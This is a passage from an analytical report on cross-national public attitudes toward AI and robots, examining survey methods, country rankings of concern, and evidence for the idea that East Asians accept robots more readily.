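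People who turned 18 after 2021 can't alone explain this rise. The under-30 group covers 12 birth years, and people born in about seven of the 2026 group's years were already adults in 2021. If the share of them who were mainly concerned had stayed at 31%, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be mainly concerned to bring the average to 55%. Many people who were already adults must therefore have changed their minds. If the age gap can close within five years in the United States, the Greek gap may not last either, and a country won't necessarily become more relaxed about AI as its older citizens die.

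Repeated surveys can identify sudden changes like these, but they are less useful for gradual ones. A person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. So if worry rises by one point with each year of age, the figures will look the same as if worry rose by one point each calendar year and each new birth year started one point lower. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart, however much data they have, without a further assumption, such as that ageing has no effect between 30 and 50.

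Interviewing the same people repeatedly shows which individuals changed their minds, but it doesn't remove this problem, because they all get older as the years pass. The survey that Stephany and Duszynski used questioned different people each year, so they matched respondents with similar ones from the other wave. This is a reasonable substitute, but the matched people may differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

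Surveys a few months apart avoid most of the difficulty, since respondents barely age between them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results by age group from two American surveys of about 1,300 people each, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. With samples of that size, a change of about 4 percentage points or more in the national figure would be hard to attribute to chance, but a change within an age group would need to be considerably larger.

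### How the age mix can create a national difference

A large age gap can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose that two samples contain only Greeks aged 18 to 34 and Greeks aged 50 or over, and that 18% of the younger group and 59% of the older group are mainly concerned in both. If 70% of the first sample are older, the overall figure is

*0.7 × 59% + 0.3 × 18% = 46.7%*

If 30% of the second sample are older, it is

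*0.3 × 59% + 0.7 × 18% = 30.3%*

In the first sample 47% are concerned and in the second 30%, although people of the same age hold the same views in both. If the samples came from two countries, a reader might mistake this difference for a cultural one. It equals the 40-point difference in the share of older people multiplied by the 41-point age gap in concern, or about 16 points.

The gender mix matters much less, because samples rarely differ by more than about 10 points in their share of women. Even with a gender gap as large as Britain's, a 10-point difference would change the overall figure by only 1.5 points.

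Weighting each sample to match its own country's population corrects for a panel with too many young people, but not for real age differences between countries. The median age is about 20 in Nigeria and about 45 in Greece, so representative samples of adults in the two countries would still have very different age mixes. The national figures would be accurate, but comparing them wouldn't show whether Nigerians and Greeks of the same age see AI differently.

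Researchers can find that out by comparing people of the same age directly or by weighting both samples to the same age mix. If both samples above were half young and half old, each would show 38.5%, and the apparent national difference would disappear.

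## Comparing national levels of hope and fear about AI

In a Pew survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025, half of Americans but only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. No two countries were further apart, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Other large surveys rank some of the same countries differently, partly because their questions covered different topics. None of the questions compared below was about human extinction or humans losing control of the future.

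### What the surveys asked

- Daily life: Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report how all 25 countries answered Pew's question about concern and excitement.
- Help or harm: the World Risk Poll, which a British safety charity runs with Gallup, asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, 39% of people across 121 countries said "help" in 2021 and 28% said "harm".
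- Products and services: the Ipsos AI Monitor asks online panels whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, separately, nervous. In the newest edition, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the two feelings are almost equally common, and many people have both.
- Fear of AI in six jobs: Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, surveyed 10,000 people.
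- Willingness to give AI a social role: Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analyzed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries.

The AI figures below come from the 2019 and 2021 waves of the World Risk Poll, so they predate ChatGPT. The poll conducted a newer wave of 143,459 interviews in 140 countries in 2025. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists that wave's priorities as climate beliefs, extreme weather and disaster warnings, and includes AI among the topics added in earlier waves.

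### How "less worried" becomes "enthusiastic"

Only 22% of South Koreans were mainly excited about AI, while 61% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were mainly concerned was 34 points lower than in the United States, but the share who were mainly excited was only 12 points higher. Most of the difference is in the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which some people may choose out of habit. Sweden also had 22% mainly excited, and Israel had the most, at 29%. Japan's results (28% mainly concerned, 55% equally both, 16% mainly excited) were almost identical to Germany's (29%, 53% and 17%).

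The middle answer may also include people who feel little of either. In Britain, 13% told Pew they were mainly excited and 46% said they were equally excited and concerned. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 29% of Britons say AI products and services excite them, while 62% say they make them nervous. If the two samples were alike and Pew's 13% would all be among Ipsos' 29%, at most 16 of the 46 points could be people who call themselves excited. The surveys differ in timing and wording, so this is only a rough check, but South Korea's 61% could also include many people who don't feel strongly about AI.

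Writers often describe such answers as stronger feelings. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* calls people in China "particularly enthusiastic" and notes that in 2019 only 9% expected AI to be mostly harmful. But the other 91% would include anyone who expected neither help nor harm, or had no idea. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* gives better evidence of hope, reporting that in 2021, 57% of people in East Asia expected AI to mostly help and 13% expected it to mostly harm. This is still a forecast, and a person can expect a technology to help her country without being keen on it. Dong and colleagues also turn a forecast into a feeling when they describe the 11% of East Asians and 47% of North Americans who expected harm in 2019 as "worried".

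Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) says that Southeast Asian countries "remain among the world's most optimistic about AI". It also reports that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years, but this figure doesn't measure optimism, since it would include a translator who expects to lose her job. Reports can exaggerate fear too. Tangermann, in *International Polling Shows Fear of AI Across the World*, writes that much of the world is "growing deeply concerned", but Pew's results for most of these countries come from one round of interviews, which can't show whether concern is growing. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

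### Fear of AI in particular jobs

Dong and her colleagues recruited 500 people in each of 20 countries through an online panel, matching each national sample to the population by age and gender. Participants rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist needed each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and imagination. They then rated how much of each trait AI could show at its full potential, and then how much they feared AI in each job. Fear was high in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and low in Japan, Turkey and China.

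The researchers propose that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks what the job needs. Suppose Anna thinks a care worker's warmth should be 90 out of 100 and that AI could reach 40. Deniz, in another country, thinks 60 is enough and that AI could reach 50. Anna's mismatch is 50 points and Deniz's is 10, so Anna should be more afraid. Of that 40-point difference, 30 points come from what they expect of a care worker and only 10 from what they think of AI. Countries can therefore differ in their fear of AI largely because people have different ideas about what a job requires.

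The team registered this prediction in advance, and it held both for individuals and for differences between countries. The model also explains how people in a country could be relaxed about AI journalists but alarmed by AI judges. It is less clear whether the mismatch causes the fear. People who already fear AI may rate its potential lower. Everyone also answered the fear questions last, so some may have tried to be consistent with their earlier ratings. The model doesn't explain why people in different countries expect different things of a judge or a priest.

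Yankouskaya and her colleagues used an online survey from July and August 2023, in which people were most willing to accept AI as a companion, followed by a mental health advisor, a teacher and a doctor. The wording may have contributed to this order. The companion would "support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like an assistant than a friend, and the advisor would discuss only a "minor" problem. The teacher, by contrast, would teach the respondent's child, and the doctor would diagnose the respondent.

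Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness in all four roles. After the researchers adjusted for this trust and for optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety, loneliness and gender, countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. If all 35 countries had been the same, chance would typically have produced a gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest in samples of this size. The researchers attribute the remaining differences to national context. National differences in the tendency to agree with survey statements may also contribute, because agreeing with any of the four statements indicated willingness.

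### Where the rankings conflict

The World Risk Poll figures in the table are for 2019. Those in brackets are for a whole region.

| | Concerned / equally / excited, 2025 (Poushter and colleagues) | Fear of AI in six jobs (Dong and colleagues) | AI will mostly harm (The Next Web) | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not surveyed | Low | 9% | None |
| Japan | 28 / 55 / 16 | Low | (East Asia 11%) | Partial: low fear, but concern close to Germany's |
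| South Korea | 16 / 61 / 22 | In between | (East Asia 11%) | Partial: lowest concern, but not among the lowest for fear |
| India | 19 / 39 / 16 | High | No figure | **Yes: low concern, high fear** |
| United States | 50 / 38 / 10 | High | (North America 47%) | None |
| Italy | 50 / 37 / 12 | In between | (Europe 43%) | Partial: concern equals the US, fear does not |
| United Kingdom | 39 / 46 / 13 | In between | (Europe 43%) | None |
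| France | 35 / 49 / 15 | In between | (Europe 43%) | None |
| Germany | 29 / 53 / 17 | In between | (Europe 43%) | Partial: concern below the median, but Europe expected harm |

The sources conflict most clearly on India. Dreksler and colleagues conclude from their review that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons. Dong's results fit this for China but not for India. Pew's low figure for concern in India is partly due to missing answers, since its three response categories add up to only 74%. Among Indians who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, close to Japan's 28%.

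The East Asian figure mostly describes China. If the analysts weighted countries by population, China made up about 86% of the region's adults. For the regional figure to be 11% when China's was 9%, the rest of East Asia must have averaged about 23%:

*(11 − 0.86 × 9) / 0.14 ≈ 23*

Because the published figures are rounded, the true average could be from about 17% to 30%. That is well below North America's 47%, but using 11% for Japan or South Korea would probably understate how many people there expected harm.

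Surveys also conflict on Southeast Asia. Ipsos finds people in Asia more excited about AI than average, and Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* names Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia among the most excited countries in an earlier edition of the survey. Pew found only 14% of Indonesians more excited than concerned, slightly below the 25-country median of 16%. Question wording explains part of the difference, because the 49% of Indonesians who were equally excited and concerned could tell Ipsos that they were excited. But Roupakia reports that the World Risk Poll also found people in Southeast Asia less hopeful than average, with 36% of men and 30% of women expecting AI to mostly help, compared with 42% and 35% worldwide.

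Small differences in rank mean little. A sample's margin of error depends on its size *n*, the percentage *p*, and a "design effect" (*deff*), which measures how much precision weighting costs:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √deff*

In the 2025 World Risk Poll, the margin of error is about 4.4 points for South Korea and 3.6 for Japan, so chance could plausibly explain a gap between them of up to nearly 6 points. By that standard, Pew's 12-point gap between Japan and South Korea is probably real, but its 1-point gap between Japan and Germany is too small to interpret.

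### Who answered, and how

Online panels can make a country look more familiar with AI than it is. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026) reports an online survey for Google that asked people how much they knew about AI tools, while Pew asked how much they had heard or read about AI.

| | Heard or read a lot (Poushter and colleagues) | Know a lot (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 4% |
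| France | 52% | 6% |
| Germany | 51% | 9% |
| United States | 47% | 8% |
| South Korea | 21% | 14% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 27% |
| India | 14% | 39% |

The order is almost exactly reversed. In Japan, wording or modesty could explain the difference, since people can hear a lot about something and still feel that they know little. That can't explain the difference in India, because anyone who knows a lot about AI must have heard a lot about it. The online survey probably reached a much better informed group than Pew's face-to-face interviews, though some people may also have exaggerated their knowledge.

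In Pew's sample, only 46% of Indians had heard at least a little about AI, yet 74% said how they felt about it. At least 28% therefore gave an opinion without reporting that they had heard of AI, so India's results may be particularly sensitive to question wording.

India may have ranked high on fear in Dong's study because the study focused on jobs such as doctor and judge, or because Indian respondents tend to give high ratings on a 100-point scale. The make-up of the online panel probably doesn't explain the ranking. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly tend to be more excited about AI, so an online sample should make Indians look less afraid.

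Differences in survey method may also have affected the results. In the United States and Australia, two of the three most concerned countries, Pew relied mainly or partly on online questionnaires. Elsewhere, people spoke to an interviewer, and some may have given more positive answers out of politeness. The difference in method can't explain most of the American result, since 45% of Canadians said they were mainly concerned when Pew interviewed them by phone.

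Willingness to take part varies even more. The median response rate in the 2025 World Risk Poll was 3% in Northern and Western Europe and 4% in Eastern Asia, but 65% in Southern Asia and 72% in Eastern Africa. Germany's respondents are therefore more comparable with Japan's than with India's, because the people who agreed to answer in Germany and Japan are similarly unusual. In China, the pollsters used volunteers from commercial web panels, so they could not calculate a conventional response rate or margin of error.

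### Income, growth and exposure

The relationship between national income and fear of AI varies between surveys. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in poorer countries tended to be warier, and 51% in Eastern Africa expected AI to mostly harm people. But in Pew's survey, 31% of Kenyans were mainly concerned, compared with 50% of Americans, even though GDP per person is about 39 times as high in the US. Kenyans might expect AI to do harm yet not worry about it in their daily lives, where many have barely come across it and about half had heard nothing about it. In 2019, similar shares expected harm in Latin America and the Caribbean (49%) and North America (47%), despite the large difference in income.

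Economic growth explains the national differences slightly better. Fast-growing India had low concern in Pew's survey, while Italy and Greece, whose economies have stagnated for long periods, had some of the highest. Japan is an exception, because its economy has grown slowly for three decades but its people are less worried than most. Ipsos found that people in countries with more excitement about AI tended to expect more benefit to their economies. This is weak evidence that growth causes favorable attitudes, since expecting AI to bring prosperity is already a favorable opinion of it.

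Countries where more people have heard a lot about AI tend to be more worried about it. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share of people who have heard a lot about AI and the share who are mainly concerned is about 0.36, though it falls to about 0.21 without India and South Korea. Within many countries, however, people who have heard a lot are more likely to be mainly excited, so the national pattern doesn't mean that news about AI frightens people.

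### Trust and media

Among some of the most and least concerned countries, concern about AI is lower where trust in government is higher. In India, 89% trust their country to regulate AI effectively and 19% are mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, 22% trust their country to do so and 47% are mainly concerned. But in Indonesia, 74% trust their country to regulate AI, and concern is about the same as in the median country.

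Even a fairly strong effect of trust would explain only part of these gaps. If people who lack this trust were 15 points more likely to be mainly concerned, the 67-point difference in trust between India and Greece would account for about 10 of the 28 points between them in concern. Attitudes toward AI could also affect trust, because someone who sees little danger in AI may think it easy to regulate. Pew found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI tended to trust their country more to regulate it, which is consistent with influence in either direction.

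Governments can make this explanation hard to test. In Saudi Arabia, where Dong found high fear of AI, the 2025 World Risk Poll did not include a question about whether the government cared about people's wellbeing. It also left the question out in Bahrain, Kuwait, Morocco, Niger, Oman and Tajikistan.

Media coverage might explain some national differences, but Pew asked only how much people had heard about AI, not whether what they had heard was good or bad. A better test would rate the tone of each country's news over several years and check whether opinion changed after the tone did. A comparison at one moment couldn't show whether coverage shaped opinion, because editors may also write what they think their readers already believe.

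### Extinction and loss of control

"Take over" in the title *Who lets AI take over?* refers to AI doing tasks such as teaching and diagnosis, not to AI controlling humanity. Someone who would let an AI teach her child may still firmly oppose putting one in command of an army.

Some polls come closer to measuring how much priority people think AI should have. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. It ranked ahead of immigration and energy security, but people could have chosen it because they worried about jobs, crime or privacy.

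In 2026, Gallup is asking people in more than 140 countries about their awareness of AI, their use of it and their attitudes toward it. Lau and Nugroho say in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardized global data on these topics exist yet, and that a question people easily understand in one country may confuse people in another. A question about extinction would have the same problem, so pollsters would first need to find out whether people had heard of AI.

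## Testing the claim that East Asians accept robots more readily

Studies comparing Japan with the West have mostly found small differences in attitudes toward robots, despite the popular idea that Japan loves robots and the West fears them. Americans or Europeans were often more positive than Japanese people. The studies covered robots that would work for people or keep them company. None measured how bad people think extinction would be, or whether they would accept robots in humanity's place.

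The idea sounds like a single claim but makes separate predictions:

- Stated attitudes: Japanese people should speak more favorably of robots when a researcher asks.
- Automatic attitudes: robots should bring good things to mind faster in Japan than elsewhere.
- Behavior: Japanese people should be readier to trust a robot, help it or take its advice.
- Daily use: they should buy more robots and keep using them.

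Some of these could be true and others false. A nurse in Osaka might work beside a lifting robot every day because her hospital bought it, dislike it, and still tell a researcher that she likes it. Vasudevan (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes Toward Robots*, points out that the Japanese think of their culture as friendly to robots, which may influence what individuals say.

### Dislike of robots in seven countries

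The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), first developed in Japan, has 14 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover interacting with robots, their influence on society (such as a bad influence on children), and emotions (such as unease about robots that really have feelings). Each topic has its own average score, and higher scores mean more negative attitudes. The NARS can show that one group dislikes robots less than another, but it is less suited to showing that anyone loves them, because people who love robots and people who never think about them might both disagree with every negative statement.

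Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave the questionnaire to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people, most of them students. The Japanese worried more than the Dutch about robots' influence on society, although the researchers had expected them to be particularly positive. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.2, so it could be small or very large. Nationality made no clear difference on the other two topics. The Chinese participants all lived in the Netherlands, so they are poor evidence about attitudes in China.

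*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) extended the comparison to 467 people in seven countries. About half came from universities and the rest from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

| | People | From Aibo communities | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
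| United Kingdom | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots and about robots' social influence. The Japanese were more positive than Germans about interacting with robots, by nearly 0.5 standard deviations, but more negative about emotions in those interactions, by about 0.4. These results don't support the idea that the West fears robots any more than they support the idea that Japan loves them. Higher scores are more negative, and only the 21 Mexicans averaged above the scale's midpoint of 3 on any topic.

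Vasudevan quotes Bartneck and colleagues' conclusion that the Japanese are concerned about the impact of robots on society, but the averages don't support it well. On social influence, Japan was the third most positive of the seven countries, and significantly more positive than Germany. The 2005 comparison with the Dutch is better evidence of Japanese concern, but it is probably not independent of the 2007 study. The university half of the 2007 sample included 54 Japanese, 28 Dutch and 20 Chinese people, almost the same numbers as in 2005, so many of the same people probably appear in both.

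Differences in the share of Aibo fans also complicate the ranking, because fans were more positive than other people on all three topics. If fans scored half a point lower (more positive) than others in every country, Japan's larger share of fans would account for about 0.11 of its 0.35-point advantage over Germany on interaction. On social influence, where Japan and the Netherlands were almost level, the Japanese would be about 0.17 points more negative than the Dutch if both samples had the same share of fans. The true correction is harder to work out, because the gap between fans and others varied by country.

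The researchers translated the questionnaire with several rounds of back-translation and checked that answers to questions on the same topic were correlated. These precautions are useful, but they don't establish scalar invariance, which is necessary for comparing national averages.

### Measuring automatic associations

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) infers automatic preferences from reaction times. In the version that Vasudevan used, people sorted pictures and words with two keys:

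1. They sorted silhouettes into robots and humans.
2. They sorted words into pleasant and unpleasant.
3. They did both at once, with, for example, one key for robots and pleasant words and the other for humans and unpleasant words.
4. They sorted the silhouettes again with the keys swapped.
5. They did both tasks at once with the new keys, so that humans now shared a key with pleasant words.

Someone who associates humans with pleasant things should find the last step easier than the third. Half the participants did the two combinations in the opposite order. The score, *D*, is the difference in speed relative to how much that person's reaction times vary:

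*D = (average time when humans share a key with pleasant words − average time when robots do) / standard deviation of the times*

If someone takes 780 milliseconds on average in the first case and 900 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, *D* is −0.4. A negative score means the person favors humans. A second test used pictures of weapons and harmless objects instead of words. In that test, a positive score meant the person linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

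Vasudevan emailed random samples of faculty at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. This avoided the usual reliance on students and robot fans. However, 95% of the Japanese were men, compared with 52% of the Americans, so the table compares only men. The last column gives the approximate size of each gap in standard deviations.

| | Japanese men | American men | Gap |
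|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers people (−3) or robots (+3) | −1.76 | −2.23 | 0.4 |
| Feels cold (−5) or warm (+5) toward robots | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| Finds people (−3) or robots (+3) more threatening | −0.43 | −0.86 | 0.3 |
| Finds robots threatening (−5) or safe (+5) | 0.02 | −0.51 | 0.3 |
| IAT with pleasant words | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| IAT with weapons | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.2 |

Both groups clearly preferred people, but the Japanese preference was a little weaker and their feelings toward robots were a little warmer. The groups did not differ on the pleasant-words test. If about 400 men completed it, as in the weapons test, the interval for the gap extends about 0.2 standard deviations either way. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the one in stated preference.

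Stated preference and the IAT may measure different things, so the results don't show that the Japanese professors secretly liked robots no more than the Americans did. The two measures were almost unrelated within each country, with correlations of −0.05 in Japan and 0.05 in the United States. The IAT is also relative, so a score of −0.40 could come from good associations with people rather than bad ones with robots. It also picks up associations that people have learned without sharing the attitude behind them. Someone who has watched many films about killer robots may quickly link robots with weapons without being afraid of robots.

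The answers about threat are inconsistent even without the IAT. Men in both countries rated people as safer than robots on separate scales, but called people more threatening when comparing the two directly. Vasudevan tried to combine related questions into overall scores, as researchers usually do, but the answers were not consistent enough. Whether the Japanese seem more accepting can therefore depend on which question a writer picks. In the direct comparison, they rated robots as more threatening relative to people than the Americans did.

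Some of the differences may come from a habit of choosing middle answers, which researchers have often found to be more common in Japan than in the United States. If Japanese men felt exactly as American men did but moved every answer a fifth of the way toward the middle of the scale, their average preference would be −1.78, very close to the −1.76 that Vasudevan found. On the NARS, the same habit would make the Japanese look more negative, because most averages there are on the positive side of the midpoint. The American score of 1.49 for interaction would become 1.79, close to Japan's 1.75. The habit could therefore make the Japanese look fonder of robots than Americans in one study and warier in another. It can't explain the difference in warmth, where the Japanese average was further from the middle.

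People also had different machines in mind. Several Japanese life scientists told Vasudevan that they first thought of the robots they use for laboratory experiments. A person can find such robots very useful without feeling warm toward them. Across the whole sample, people who were not at all familiar with robots rated their warmth toward robots at 1.53, compared with 0.45 for everyone else. That gap is twice the one between Japanese and American men.

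### A robot for the home

Asking about a particular machine avoids some of this confusion. In an online study, 36 Japanese and 66 German adults saw photographs of one of two household robots. The robots had the same wheeled body, but one had a plain sensor head and the other a cartoonish face.

The Japanese participants were less willing than the Germans to accept the robot in their surroundings (about 3.3 out of 7, compared with 3.9) and expected it to be less easy to use (3.4, compared with 4.5). The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they liked the robot, how anxious it made them or how uncanny they found it. But the samples were small, with a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations for a difference between the groups, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Both groups saw the robot as a machine (about 6 out of 7) rather than a friend (about 2). Some Japanese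 participants complained that they didn't know enough about robots to judge one.

One result did support the claim. On average, the Japanese would have paid about €7,400 for the robot, and the Germans about €2,300. But the standard deviation of the Japanese offers was about €14,400, which suggests that a few people named very large sums. For example, three offers of €50,000 and 33 of €3,500 would produce almost the same average. The median offers would be more informative.

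### Encounters with robots

In *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020) reviewed 50 studies from two decades of research. They conclude that after interacting with social robots, Westerners generally seem to view them *more* positively than Easterners do, but that preferences vary with the robot and the situation. The table gives some of the comparisons they describe.

| People compared | Situation | More favorable response |
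|---|---|---|
| 54 Americans, 58 Japanese | Rating pictures of robots | Americans |
| 56 Australians, 55 Japanese | Meeting a lifelike female android made in Japan | Australians |
| 47 French, 22 Japanese | Watching a humanoid robot walk | French |
| 160 Americans, 160 Chinese | Receiving a robot's advice | Americans |
| 91 Americans, 67 Austrians, 79 Japanese | Judging whether to help a robot that had failed | No clear difference |
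| 120 Americans, 141 Japanese | Interacting with a group of robots | Japanese |
| 19 Serbian, 17 Japanese autistic children | Therapy with a small humanoid robot | Japanese |
| 25 Europeans, 24 Japanese, 26 Koreans | Considering a robot tutor for children | Koreans |

Counting the studies on each side wouldn't settle the question, because they differ in size and quality, and journals may have been more willing to publish surprising results, such as Japanese people disliking robots. Lim and colleagues did not calculate an average effect across the studies because the methods and measures vary too much. Most of the studies also report what people said about a robot rather than what they did. The exceptions include the study of children's engagement in therapy and the advice experiment, in which the Chinese students were less likely to follow the robot's recommendation, whether it spoke directly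 or indirectly.

Even a real difference in behavior may have little to do with robots. In another experiment that Lim and colleagues describe, 67 Americans reported more trust in a robot assistant than 68 Chinese participants did, but they also reported more trust in a human assistant. Researchers who had tested only the robot could have concluded that Americans are more accepting of robots. To avoid this mistake, they need to test whether the gap between countries is larger for the robot than for a person in the same job.

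Opinions can also change once people see a robot at work. American and Japanese childcare workers were both skeptical about robots in their centers. But when researchers brought small toy robots to Japanese parents and preschool children, the parents were enthusiastic about having the robots in nurseries, even some whose children seemed uneasy. That part of the study had no American group, so American parents might have reacted the same way.

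### Buying and using robots

The claim is probably popular mainly because Japan has so many robots. Vasudevan cites a figure from The Economist that Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States by 2000. But a company can install a welding robot because labor is scarce or its competitors have one, so the figure doesn't show that Japanese workers or customers liked robots.

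The Japanese men in Vasudevan's study also reported about 69% more encounters with robots than the American men did, counting things like reading about robots, touching one or programming one. Yet the two groups did not differ on the pleasant-words test, so people can evidently have more experience of robots without having better automatic associations with them. In both countries, those with more experience preferred people to robots slightly less strongly, but the correlations were only about 0.14.

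Ownership would be a more direct measure, since people usually choose what they buy for their homes. In the 2007 study, members of Aibo communities who had interacted with one were more positive about robots than those who had not, but owning one made no further difference. That result doesn't show how often people in each country would choose to own a robot. A fair test would offer the same robot to randomly chosen households in several countries, at a price adjusted for income, and check how many still used it a year later.

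### Who stood for East and West

Several problems recur in this research, and some could produce a cultural difference where none exists.

A study of visitors to a robotics exhibition found that younger Japanese people did not necessarily like robots more than older ones. Vasudevan criticizes the study because such an exhibition would attract robot enthusiasts of every age. A comparison between countries is even less fair if one country's participants come from an exhibition and another's from a university course.

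Several studies relied on students or professors, and many samples are tiny. Lim and colleagues include a brain study that compared one Japanese person with one Chinese person. Only the Japanese participant's motor cortex responded to a robot's Japanese-style greeting, but this could just as well be a difference between two individuals.

Participants in the reviewed studies met or saw different robots: a robotic seal, a robotic rabbit with movable ears, Lego machines, small humanoids and an android that looked like a woman. In one comparison, Americans preferred very humanlike androids more than the Japanese did, and conventional robots less. A study that showed only androids could therefore have reached a different conclusion from one that showed only conventional robots.

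Studies often use Japan to represent the East and the United States to represent the West, but attitudes can differ between countries in the same region. For example, British psychology students trusted a small humanoid robot more than Italian students did, though they were less willing to use one in their future work.

Treating East Asians as one group hides differences between countries. In the 2007 NARS study, Japanese participants' interaction scores were further from those of Chinese participants (0.42 points) than from those of Germans (0.35 points). The Japanese and Chinese participants together average 1.86, while the Americans, Britons, Dutch and Germans together average 1.87. These averages show almost no difference between East and West, despite larger differences within both groups. Japan and South Korea also differ. In student surveys, the Japanese tended to grant humanoid robots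 more autonomy than Koreans did, while Korean parents were readier than Japanese parents to use robot tutors.

### A claim the evidence can support

The evidence supports only a weaker, narrower version of the popular idea that East Asians love robots and Westerners fear them. Some Japanese and Korean groups have spoken slightly more favorably than some Western groups about robots in general, or have responded better to particular robots in particular roles. The best single piece of evidence is the stated preferences of male professors at two universities, and a difference in how people use rating scales could account for much of it. The claim also dates from before many people had talked to a capable AI, so it may not hold for chatbots, which have no body and are already part of many people's daily lives.

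## Judging the explanations offered for East Asian attitudes

Writers have offered at least seven explanations for why East Asians welcome robots, although the evidence that they do is weak. Two recent studies found clearer differences on narrower questions. Japanese people objected more than Americans did to mistreating robots, and people in China and Japan were more positive than Americans about chatting with an AI. Neither study measured how bad people think human extinction would be or whether they would accept AI successors.

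| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Shinto and folk animism: objects can have spirits | Japanese people hold animist views more than Westerners do, and those who hold them treat robots better |
| Buddhism: no permanent self sets people apart from other things | Other Buddhist countries resemble Japan, and devout Buddhists accept robots more than their nonreligious neighbors do |
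| Confucianism and Daoism: humans are part of a larger, changing order | Chinese people are less troubled than Westerners by the thought of humans losing their place |
| Friendly robots in fiction | People who grew up with these stories like robots more than others in the same country |
| Labor shortage | Other countries with aging populations like robots too |
| Government promotion | Attitudes improve after campaigns, perhaps mainly in what people say to researchers |
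| Exposure | The gap shrinks when researchers compare people with equal experience of robots |

Supporters often combine several of these explanations. The roboticist Takanishi lists traditional mechanical dolls, manga, a distinctive religious outlook, Japan's peaceful history and "the Japanese use of the brain". A list like that is hard to refute, because when one cause fails a test, supporters can point to another.

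### Spirits in tools

Animism is the belief or intuition that objects, places and other non-human things can have a spirit. Kitano (2006) argues in *‘Rinri’* that Japanese people traditionally saw spirits in the sun, mountains and trees, and later in tools as well. Owners used to mark a tool with their name and the date they first used it, when its spirit was believed to come to life. Some people still take broken tools to a temple or shrine for ritual burning. In December 2005, a robot company took its humanoid Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the industry's success.

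Kitano combines this with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she interprets as keeping relationships harmonious by knowing one's place in them. A robot that serves its owner well can have such a place, so people can accept it without first deciding what robots and humans fundamentally are. She thinks that question interests Western philosophers more than Japanese engineers.

Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), objects that believing a thing has a soul is different from being friendly to it. Someone who hits a faulty television is treating it as alive, but not kindly. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire spirits sometimes curse people. Kureha also cites a study of children who "abused" a robot even though they saw it as humanlike.

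The belief that objects can have souls does seem to be more common in Japan. Kureha describes two surveys in which Japanese students were more likely to say so than British and Irish or American students. But most of the robot studies he reviews did not find Japanese people especially friendly toward robots.

The tradition may also be more recent than it sounds. Kureha traces the idea that Japanese spirits have moved into machines back to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao, and the term "techno-animism" to a 1983 essay. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, argues that the theory repeats the government's branding of Japan as a robot kingdom. He points out that many factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s, then stopped as robots became common. If workers had sincerely believed that the robots had spirits, more robots would have given them more reason to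 hold ceremonies, though managers may have found the ceremonies too time-consuming.

### Is it wrong to shoot a robot?

In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested the animist explanation on 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated 13 cases of mistreatment from completely acceptable (1) to completely unacceptable (7). In one case, a person repeatedly fires a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. The researchers also measured religious belief, attendance at religious sites, animism and anthropocentrism, which here means putting humans at the center of the world and above everything else.

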